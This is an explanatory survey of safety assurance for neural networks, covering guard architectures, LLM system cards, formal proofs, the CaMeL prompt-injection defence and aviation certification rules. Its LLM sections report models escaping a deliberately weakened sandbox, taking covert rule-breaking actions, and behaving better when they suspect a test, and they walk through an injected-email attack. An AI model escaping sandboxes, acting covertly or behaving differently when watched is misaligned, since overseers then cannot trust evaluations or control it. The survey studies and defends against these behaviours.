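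Proponents of wrapping a network in a small conventional guard argue that testing alone cannot support a claim of a very low failure rate. Engineers must also thoroughly understand how the component works, which proponents consider infeasible for a trained network. Engineers can, however, specify, inspect and fully verify the guard. If it can prevent all the dangerous failures, the safety case needs only weak assumptions about the network.

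Bloomfield and Rushby add that the strongest claims are possible when the guard is possibly free of faults. Engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two unreliable components, because both may fail on the same difficult inputs. A guard with no faults doesn't fail on any input, so they can instead multiply the network's failure rate by the probability that the guard contains any fault. If the network fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the probability of a fault in the guard is 1 in 10,000, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 10 million. The 1 in 10,000 figure is the weak point, because it rests on the engineers' judgement of their own verification.

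If a drone is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed region of airspace, its guard needs no machine learning. A conventional navigation system can determine the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible. An autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track, for example, doesn't need to recognise other road users.

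### When the guard has to perceive the world

A car in ordinary traffic needs a guard that can detect pedestrians, and the best way to detect them is with a neural network. The guard therefore depends on the same kind of component it is supposed to make safe. Bae, Roh and Choi (2025) note in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* that the guarantees of most controllers with safety certificates assume the true state is known. If a sensor can overestimate distance by at most 2 metres, the braking filter can subtract 2 metres from every reading, but it cannot correct in this way for a pedestrian the system has not detected.

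Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the problem with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unspecified object, a bicycle and an unknown, and never worked out where she was heading. Even a perfect rule for avoiding collisions would not have helped if it had relied on this output.

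A guard can avoid neural networks by using a simple radar and emergency braking, but it then protects against fewer dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, of which forward collisions are only a part. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did not prevent sideways collisions at intersections. False alarms can also cause accidents by making the car brake suddenly.

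Their first reply is diversity, which means adding a second perception system with different sensors, software or training data that may detect what the first one misses. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such combinations are generally more reliable, but nobody can show by testing that the two systems fail independently. If each fails on 1 demand in 10,000, the combined failure rate might be as low as 1 in 100 million if the failures are independent, or close to 1 in 10,000 if the same scenes confuse both.

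They therefore use diversity only as one layer of defence in depth. Nuclear power stations have an operational control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a verified shutdown system. The limitation system doesn't need strong assurance, because its purpose is to make expensive emergency shutdowns rare. A car could similarly have a main network, a more cautious network and a conventional emergency brake. If the main network classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the cautious network can treat it as an unknown obstacle and change lanes before the emergency brake has to act.

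Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements. In the table, an "action guard" checks the network's planned actions, and a "backup" is a conventional guard with its own perception and no machine learning.

| Arrangement | Assurance of the whole system |
|---|---|
| 1. Network alone | None |
| 2. Network and backup | Assured by the backup |
| 3. Network and an action guard that shares its perception | None, because both may miss the same object |
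| 4. Arrangement 3 with a backup | Assured by the backup, which has to act less often |
| 5. Action guard with separate neural perception | None, without a comparison of the two perceptions |
| 6. Several perception networks that build one shared picture | Weak |
| 7. Arrangement 6 with a backup | Assured by the backup, with weak assurance that it will seldom act |
| 8. Arrangement 7 with several specialised backups | Assured by the backup chosen for each situation |

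Every assured arrangement depends on a backup that works without machine learning, so the perception problem remains for any danger the backup cannot detect. Specialised backups are meant to leave fewer dangers undetected. Engineers usually define an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system is meant to operate. Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing it into "micro-ODDs", each with its own guard. In slow traffic, the guard could combine forward-looking radar with emergency braking. On a motorway, it could use cameras and conventional image processing to detect dangers further ahead, and slow the car.

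Another component must then recognise the current situation and select the right guard, and a wrong choice could leave the car with the wrong protection. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task is simple enough that engineers could conceivably do it without AI, or with trustworthy AI, but they do not claim to have demonstrated this.

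## Large language models and agents

Unlike a car's guard, which has to detect pedestrians, a guard for a general-purpose language model would have to recognise harm in any text, program or series of actions the model might produce. Developers therefore rely almost wholly on external validation for these models. Stronger guarantees exist, but each covers only a family of prompts, the software around the model or a single output.

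### Why proofs have not reached these models

A specification needs a condition P on inputs and a condition Q on outputs, and general-purpose models lack both. The input can be any text, so P excludes almost nothing. Nobody has turned "do no harm", a requirement most people would accept, into an agreed Q. The same instructions for disabling an alarm can help an electrician or a burglar, so the text alone doesn't show whether the answer is harmful. When the model is an agent, meaning it uses tools such as a browser or an email program, the harm also depends on what happens after each action.

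Model size is the other obstacle. The transformers in the 2026 verification competition were tiny compared with large language models, and the GPT-2 certificates covered only small numerical changes to the input. Even if tools such as ZonoGPT scale to much larger models, they will still need a specification to check the model against. Grammar-constrained decoding can guarantee that an answer has the right form, but not that it is safe to follow.

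### What developers and outside testers examine

Developers publish their test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, covers these areas among others:

| Area | Anthropic's finding |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | The model could help make known weapons, but not new ones |
| AI research | It is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers, and AI has not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development |
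| Cyberattacks | It matches or beats Claude Mythos 5.1 on every reported test, with no sign that it can develop new kinds of attack |
| Single harmful requests | It gives slightly fewer harmless answers than Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances |
| Work as an agent, without the usual extra safeguards | It refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison |

Many of these results show whether the model does better than earlier ones on a set of tests. They do not measure its failure rate under an operational profile, because the tests are not a random sample of real use.

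OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests for particular kinds of misconduct. One places a honeypot, a tempting but forbidden shortcut, in difficult hacking problems. Another gives the model a broken search tool and checks whether it deceives the user about the fault. OpenAI also forecasts misbehaviour by simulating the traffic of its own staff's coding agents, which is closer to sampling from real use.

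Outside organisations test some models before release. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

People can agree on measurements and still disagree about what they mean. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that nobody could be confident of this after reading METR's report. METR's estimate refers to a later internal model, so the comparison is imperfect, though Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close. He also complains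 that Anthropic doesn't state what result would have crossed its threshold for biological weapons. Unless a number is fixed beforehand, a test can only inform the judgement of whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Events outside the planned tests can also change a risk assessment. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

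Developers also use classifiers as guards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter classifiers that block most biology research and high-risk hacking tasks. When they block a request, an older Claude model answers instead. This resembles the Simplex architecture, except that neither the classifiers nor the older model is verified. Anthropic's evidence that such classifiers work comes from attempts to get past them.

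### Models that recognise a test

External validation assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. This may not be true of models that can recognise a test, as OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. The rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

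However, the trained models also reasoned more often that they were being tested. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested and more often when they believed they were not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the models are deployed.

Testers often measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions that it might be in a test. This count misses models that recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reported less spoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 than in its predecessor, but further analysis suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use anyway. For a later model, *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic found more spoken awareness than in other recent models, whereas results from Petri, its automated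 auditing tool, indicated the opposite.

The newest results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment that the model is not supposed to leave. Most tasks could be solved only by escaping. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

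A simple calculation shows how much recognition could matter. Let r be the share of tests that a model recognises, and suppose that it never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves at rate p in the rest, the measured rate is

(1 − r) × p.

If Mythos 5.2 still misbehaved 21% of the time when it did not recognise a test, it would have to recognise about 85% of the tests to produce a measured rate of 3.1%. No published evidence shows that it does. Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% while expressing less suspicion of being tested, which suggests that such a low rate doesn't require much awareness, although Opus 5.5 may also recognise tests without saying so. More tests of the same kind cannot show whether the low rates come from better behaviour or from recognising the tests. Anthropic therefore also monitors training, reviews records of the model's work inside the company and studies its internal computations.

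### Tests that reject correct answers

Tests can give wrong results even when the model behaves normally. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each with tests that check whether the model's program is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

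That amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the rest, because OpenAI had selected problems that were hard for models, and faulty tests are more likely in such problems.

The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This error has the opposite effect on scores, since a model can gain points by remembering an answer. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. An ordinary margin of error would not have revealed either error, because it covers only the chance involved in choosing the problems.

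### Bounds over a family of prompts

Testers can make a precise statistical claim if they first define a family of prompts and a rule for drawing from it at random. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to bias. Each test uses prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. The testers add a randomly drawn prefix, such as a string of random tokens or a mixture of known jailbreaks (texts designed to get past a model's safeguards). They calculate bounds on the probability that the model's responses are unbiased.

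Suppose a family combines 100 openings, 200 harmful requests and 500 cover stories, which gives 10 million prompts. Testers draw 1,000 at random, and the model gives a harmful answer to three. When there are some failures, the calculation extends the one for zero failures. The upper bound is the value of p at which three or fewer failures would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1000·p(1 − p)⁹⁹⁹ + 499,500·p²(1 − p)⁹⁹⁸ + 166,167,000·p³(1 − p)⁹⁹⁷ = 0.05.

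The solution is about 0.77%, so we can be 95% confident that the model fails on at most that share of draws from this family. As with other tests, the bound doesn't depend on the size of the model.

The bound gives limited protection against an attacker. If the failure rate were 0.77%, someone who tried 100 random prompts from the family would have a 54% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. An attacker can also choose the prompts that work best, or write one outside the family. The certificate is more useful for ordinary users, provided the family resembles what they ask and the judge recognises harmful answers.

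### Keeping untrusted text out of an agent's plan

Agents face a more specific danger called prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Training can make this less likely but provides no guarantee. CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, instead restricts what the attacker's text can influence.

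The design, by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), builds on an earlier idea of using two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a privileged model that receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, and a quarantined model that reads the untrusted text but can't use tools. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, carries out the plan and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.

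Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in a meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. The privileged model writes this plan:

```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = extract("Bob's email address", notes)
name = extract("the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = read_file(name)
send_email(address, document)
```

An attacker has edited the notes and replaced Bob's address with another. Under the security rule, the agent may send a document only to someone allowed to read it.

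| Step | What happens after the attack |
|---|---|
| Write the plan | The privileged model has not seen the notes, so the attack can't add or remove a step |
| Read the notes | The interpreter labels the text as coming from a shared file |
| Extract the address | The quarantined model returns the attacker's address, and the interpreter labels it as coming from the notes |
| Open the document | The interpreter records that only the user and Bob may read it |
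| Send the email | The interpreter finds that the attacker is not among the permitted readers and blocks the message |

The two models alone would not have stopped the attack, because the plan would have stayed the same but the agent would have sent the document to the wrong address. The labels prevent this, and the rule holds whatever either model writes, provided that the interpreter works correctly and the labels and rule are right.

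Debenedetti and colleagues tested the CaMeL defence on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks such as handling email and bank payments. The agent solved 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injection attacks in the benchmark, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025).

This design doesn't suit some tasks because the privileged model has to write the plan before the data is read. If the user says "do whatever this email asks", the model can't write the steps in advance because they depend on the email. Taking the steps from the email would reintroduce the danger.

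The rule also covers only the flow of information. If the attacker replaces the document's name with that of another file Bob may read, the agent sends the wrong file without breaking the rule. A false statement in the notes can likewise end up in a summary. Validation is still necessary to check whether the rules match what the user needs.

Sandboxes and CaMeL also leave gaps. If a sandbox allows an agent to send email, an injected instruction can put private data in a plausible message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that CaMeL checks each tool use, taking the data's origin into account. But Python makes strong guarantees about information flow difficult, partly because errors can change which steps run. For example, if a plan fetches an outside web page only when a private file contains a certain word, the page's owner can learn from a visit that the file contains the word. A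 check on message contents would miss this leak because no private text leaves the system.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes putting the labels into the programming language's type system, so that a tool could reject some unsafe plans before they run. *CaMeLoT*, from September 2026, also aims to verify plans in advance. It uses temporal logic, which can express rules about the order of events, such as requiring the user's approval before every payment. Temporal logic can also express liveness, the requirement that something eventually happens. An agent that blocks every action satisfies the approval rule but fails a liveness requirement.

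*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the CaMeL design to several agents that work together. In its example, an orchestrator agent and a database agent both receive injected text through their tools. CaMeL treats the text as untrusted in each agent, so the text can't change what either agent does next.

### Outputs that carry a proof

In formal mathematics, developers can leave the model unrestricted and check each answer. The model writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a program called a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic. This line states and proves that the min layer keeps the small vehicle network within its speed limit:

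```
theorem speed_limit (n x : ℝ) : min n x ≤ x := min_le_right n x
```

The part before `:=` is the claim, which covers every raw speed n and every distance x. The part after `:=` names the known fact that the smaller of two numbers is no larger than the second. If a model wrote `min_le_left` instead, which concerns the first number, Lean would reject the proof.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how reliable the model is. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, 90 attempts have about a 99% chance of producing at least one valid proof, and the checker discards the invalid ones. The model isn't guaranteed to find a proof, however. Chiatti and colleagues give AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, as an example. Its opaque neural network proposes the steps, and Lean guarantees that the finished proof is correct.

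The largest test so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than people could check by hand. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct a day later.

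To guard against a faulty checker, they used several independent ones, two of which have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. They also ran the checks on an exported copy that contained no executable code, in case the original files included something malicious.

A proof checker can't verify that a theorem means what people think it means. In the vehicle example, a model could prove `min n x ≤ n`, which is true but doesn't show that the vehicle stays within the speed limit. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that experts also had to confirm that the code stated the problem correctly and that the proof had no hidden assumptions. Two independent tools later confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of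 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These checks let people trust that the theorem is true even though, as the mathematician James Maynard noted, no human yet fully understands the proof.

The same method works for software if someone writes a specification of what the program must do. A model then supplies the program and a proof that it meets the specification for every input. The researcher David Dalrymple argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that such a proof requirement is harder for a model to cheat than ordinary tests, because the model can't pass by handling only the tested cases. Formally verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

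People used to write such proofs by hand, and the work grew quickly with the size of the program. AI is now making it faster. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. However, that proof was already known, and the theorem has a short, precise statement, whereas few software projects start with a specification that clear.

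### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending proof checking to actions in the physical world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, they describe a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how actions affect the world, a specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI's proposed action meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a probability, for example

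P(harm if the AI acts) ≤ P(harm if it does nothing) + ε,

where ε is the extra risk that people are willing to accept.

In the braking vehicle example, the world model contains the vehicle's speed, its distance from the obstacle and a braking strength of 5 m/s², and the specification is that the vehicle never reaches the obstacle. At 10 m/s, a verifier would accept a plan to brake from 12 metres away. On the wet road, which halves the braking strength, the vehicle would hit the obstacle even though the proof contains no mistake.

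Dickson (2024) makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the physical world only as far as the model of that world does. He argues that the most serious threats from AI involve systems such as the human body, which nobody can model or measure in enough detail. A proof that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would need a model of everything it might do in the body.

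Proponents reply that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis from May 2026, plans models that can include uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. For the vehicle, the model could allow any braking strength from 2.5 to 5 m/s². The verifier would then require 20 metres to stop from 10 m/s, and the guarantee would hold on the wet road too. The thesis also proposes monitoring the system in use to check whether observations fit the model. If the measured braking strength fell to 2 m/s², the monitor would report that the proof no longer applied, though perhaps too late to stop.

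This reply works well for brakes, where engineers know the plausible range and can accept the extra distance. It is weaker for the molecule, because a cautious model has to account for every effect that scientists cannot rule out. For a new molecule those effects include serious harm, so the verifier would reject almost every proposal. The disagreement therefore depends largely on which useful tasks have a model cautious enough to trust and precise enough for the verifier to approve some actions.

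Critics also doubt that anyone can specify harm. Proponents can avoid a general definition by writing narrow specifications, such as limits on the voltage in an electrical grid, but the guarantee then covers only the harms they list. Ammann accepts that specifications involve choices about acceptable risk and conflicting interests. The programme has sought research on how affected people could deliberate about those choices and on mathematical ways to combine their preferences.

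The thesis also notes that as AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. If AI helps write those too, people have to notice what is missing from them. The programme is developing tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Ammann lists how far AI can help with this work as an open question, since that depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI is.

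### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to develop these ideas is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that blocks any action it has not verified.

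ARIA has dropped much of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the part meant to develop specialised machine learning and moved the £18 million to its mathematical tools. Dalrymple said that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who has since replaced him as director, says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has also become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, progress has disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be openly released.

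The programme now concentrates on software that helps AI agents write and check formal models and proofs, and on using it for cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It cancelled the second round of projects on physical systems, but the first-round projects will finish as scheduled. One of these has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains after interviewing more than 80 people in the industry.

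ARIA gave speed and urgency as its reasons for choosing cybersecurity, but the choice also avoids the hardest part of Dickson's objection. A program's code defines most of what the program will do, so a model of it can be much more accurate than a model of a body or an economy. The model will still have gaps where the software interacts with hardware and people.

ARIA opened a rolling call for further cybersecurity projects in September 2026, with the first decisions due on 30 November. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* page, funded teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner will attack each verified system to look for weaknesses.

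## What evidence safety regulators accept

A test result or a proof helps get a product approved only if the regulator accepts it as evidence. Aviation regulators have a long-established system for deciding what evidence to accept, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has begun to extend it to neural networks.

### Criticality levels and objectives

In aviation, engineers work out the worst effect that an error in each component could have and give the component a development assurance level from A to E. The level determines which objectives the applicant (the company seeking approval) must meet and whether someone independent must check the work. Regulators use this approach instead of asking for a measured failure rate for software, because no practical amount of testing could show the very low rates they need. They also publish acceptable means of compliance, which are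 methods they already accept. An applicant may propose another method but must convince the regulator that it is good enough.

EASA's concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, applies this system to networks that assist people or act under their supervision. Issue 02 dates from 2024. EASA describes it as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance, and calls the means of compliance in it "anticipated". It also limits where applicants may use learned components:

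| Level | Worst effect of an error | Learned components that EASA will initially accept |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | None |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries or a few deaths | None |
| C | Major, such as a significant reduction in safety margins | Supervised learning (from labelled examples) |
| D | Minor | Supervised and unsupervised learning |

EASA says that it has little operational experience with neural network components and that some means of compliance for the highest levels don't exist yet. It makes no exception for a network with a mathematical proof.

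In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes assign a component a lower assurance level if an independent component protects against its failures. EASA does not yet allow this inside an "AI/ML constituent", which is the network together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. A safeguard inside the constituent therefore can't lower the network's assurance level.

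According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have shown that learned components can fit conventional assurance processes up to level C. One example is a network that classifies runway signs. These research demonstrations don't amount to product approval.

### The W-shaped process

Aviation engineers usually draw the development process as a V. They work down one side from requirements to code, then up the other side, checking each stage against the matching requirements. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, turned the V into a W by adding steps for data and training. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the process, which runs roughly as follows:

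1. Engineers set requirements for the system and for the part that will contain the network.
2. They collect and label data for training, validation and testing.
3. They choose the error measures, the candidate architectures and the rule for selecting a network.
4. They train networks and use the validation data to select one.
5. They measure the selected network's performance on the test data and study its failures.
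6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check the converted network's accuracy, speed and memory use, and install it in the system.
8. They check independently that the data were representative and correctly used.
9. They verify the requirements of the complete system.

Engineers check the network again after conversion because the aircraft's computer may round numbers differently. In Issue 02, learning objectives have the prefix LM and implementation objectives have the prefix IMP.

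### Bounds on generalisation

Objective LM-04 asks for a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a network performs on new data than on its training data. The bound has the form

P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ,

where ε is the largest acceptable gap and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. EASA gives this example:

gap < √[(d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n].

Here n is the number of training examples, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of networks is.

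The network architecture that Christensen and colleagues chose for HCAS, their simplified horizontal collision-avoidance system, has 21,105 weights. As a rough guide, suppose that d is also 21,105. With 53,792 random training examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.80, so a network that made no errors in training could still be wrong on up to 80% of new inputs. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would require about 2.6 billion examples.

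EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data. It suggests using a large separate test set instead, because the resulting bound doesn't depend on the network's complexity. By a standard inequality, about 15,000 independent tests from the same distribution as the inputs in use are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate in use is at most one percentage point above the test error rate.

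### Requirements, stability and robustness

Under LM-10, applicants are to verify the trained network against its requirements. EASA recommends testing the network and confirming by analysis that the test cases cover every requirement. The faulty vehicle network could still pass, because tests at the 21 evenly spaced distances would cover the speed-limit requirement but miss the spike.

Testing under LM-12 is more likely to reveal the fault. LM-12 covers stability, or how the output responds to small disturbances such as sensor noise. EASA wants these tests throughout the operational design domain, including at singular points and edge cases. At a distance of 0.50, an error of 0.01 in the reading can raise the vehicle's speed from 0.400 to 0.508. If engineers also treat the points where the network's slope changes as singular points, they will test 0.52 and find the violation.

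LM-11 concerns the stability of training, such as whether small changes to the data or a different random start would produce a very different network. LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions, including snow and fog for a camera system. Applicants must also test inputs unlike the training data and inputs chosen to cause errors. EASA calls formal methods "promising" for this objective but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations. It suggests using a solver to find harmful inputs, then adding them to the training data.

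Under IMP-11, EASA describes requirements-based testing of the converted network as "necessary", both on the aircraft's computer and with the real sensors or representative connections to them. Under IMP-06, applicants must also verify that conversion has not damaged the network's properties. EASA expects this to require specific verification methods, and gives formal methods as an example. IMP-06 is the only objective described here for which EASA expects ordinary tests not to be enough.

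### Which objectives a Safety Net meets

A Safety Net is built by checking a network at every grid point and storing the right answer wherever the network is wrong. Christensen and colleagues argue that this exhaustive check fully or partly meets 11 of the 28 learning and implementation objectives. This is their own assessment, not a finding by EASA.

| Objectives | What the exhaustive check establishes | What it leaves open |
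|---|---|---|
| LM-04 and LM-14, generalisation bounds | The combined system makes no errors at any grid point | Inputs between grid points |
| LM-09, measured performance | The network's exact error rate on the grid | How often each input occurs in flight |
| LM-10, requirements of the trained network | Agreement with the table at every grid point | Mistakes in the table |
| LM-12 and IMP-09, stability | Correct answers at all edge and corner cases on the grid | The effect of sensor noise |
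| LM-13 and IMP-10, robustness | No untested grid point within the permitted range | Inputs outside the range, and wrong readings inside it |
| IMP-11, requirements of the installed network | Agreement with the table for the software that was checked | Tests on the aircraft's computer and with its sensors |
| LM-16 and IMP-12, completeness | An exact count of the grid points checked | Requirements that the table doesn't express |

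The case for exhaustive checking is strongest on completeness. EASA asks for performance tests that cover all pairs of operating parameters. For one HCAS network, 1,681 well-chosen grid points would include every pair of values, but the exhaustive check covers all 53,792 points.

The claim about stability is weaker. The system rounds bearings to the nearest 9 degrees, so it treats 4.4 degrees as 0 and 4.6 as 9. A sensor error of 0.2 degrees can therefore change the advisory, even though both stored answers agree with the table. Engineers would have to compare neighbouring grid points to find where this happens.

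The gap concerning the aircraft's computer would be easier to close. On a workstation, Christensen and colleagues measured about 20 millionths of a second per advisory for HCAS and 46 for VCAS, its vertical counterpart. At those speeds, checking every grid point of both systems takes about half an hour. A computer 100 times slower would need about two days. A full check would also show whether conversion had changed any answer on the grid. Objective IMP-06, which is missing from the mapping, concerns such changes.

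Christensen and colleagues conclude that even their worst network can still be certified, because the table corrects all its errors. But they warn that a wrong collision-avoidance advisory could be catastrophic, which suggests level A or B. EASA does not yet accept learned components at those levels, so the system could meet all 11 objectives and still be ineligible.

### Rules still in preparation

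EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent, and renumbers the objectives. Christensen and colleagues explain that the proposal splits LM-04 into a bound stated in advance and a check made afterwards. They argue that a Safety Net meets the second part, but accept that the usual theoretical bounds are still too loose to meet the first.

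EASA has also started to write binding rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (EASA, 2026). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would add these specifications to the rules for each area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

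Industry is preparing a separate process standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European partner EUROCAE calls ED-324. The draft opened for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee's slides from that month gave June 2026 as the target for publication (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). In 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming. EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information in June 2027, along with an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

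The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. The roadmap sets out principles, such as introducing AI step by step and starting with lower-risk uses, but it has no detailed list of objectives like EASA's.

### Structured arguments and other industries

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York that can be used in any industry. Developers write a structured argument that the network is safe enough for its role and support each claim with evidence. For the vehicle's speed limit, they could combine a proof that N(x) ≤ x for every reading with road tests showing that the readings are accurate. They have to explain why the two together are sufficient, which makes it harder to present a proof about the network as a proof about the vehicle.

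ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, takes a similar approach for the car industry and supplements existing vehicle safety standards. It calls for an assurance argument covering the AI component's requirements, data, design, testing and operation.

For industry in general, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI technology into three classes by how far it can meet existing functional-safety standards. Class I technology can meet them as they are, Class II needs additional methods, and nobody has yet identified adequate methods for Class III. The report offers only guidance, but a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements.

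The EU AI Act is much less specific about evidence. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, but it sets no general error limit and doesn't require proofs. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes a delay to these duties, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. In aviation, the requirements take effect through EASA's own rules, so EASA drafted NPA 2025-07.

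### Credit for a property by design

None of these regimes gives a property more credit simply because it follows from the architecture, or sets a level above which applicants must replace tests of a network with a proof. EASA relies mainly on testing at levels C and D, apart from the check on conversion. It doesn't yet accept learned components at levels A and B, whatever the evidence.

A property built into the architecture can still make an objective easier to meet. EASA recommends testing for LM-10 but doesn't require it, so an applicant could offer the algebra behind the min layer as evidence that the vehicle obeys its speed limit. There is a precedent in conventional aviation software, where DO-333, a supplement to the main standard, allows formal analysis to replace some tests. The applicant would still have to test the installed system under IMP-11 and show that the converted code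 computes the minimum correctly.

The advantage grows when the product changes. EASA considers four kinds of change to an approved network: a new location, a new function, new training software and a new processor. The applicant must verify the component's requirements again after any of these, but could reuse the algebra even if the network is retrained.

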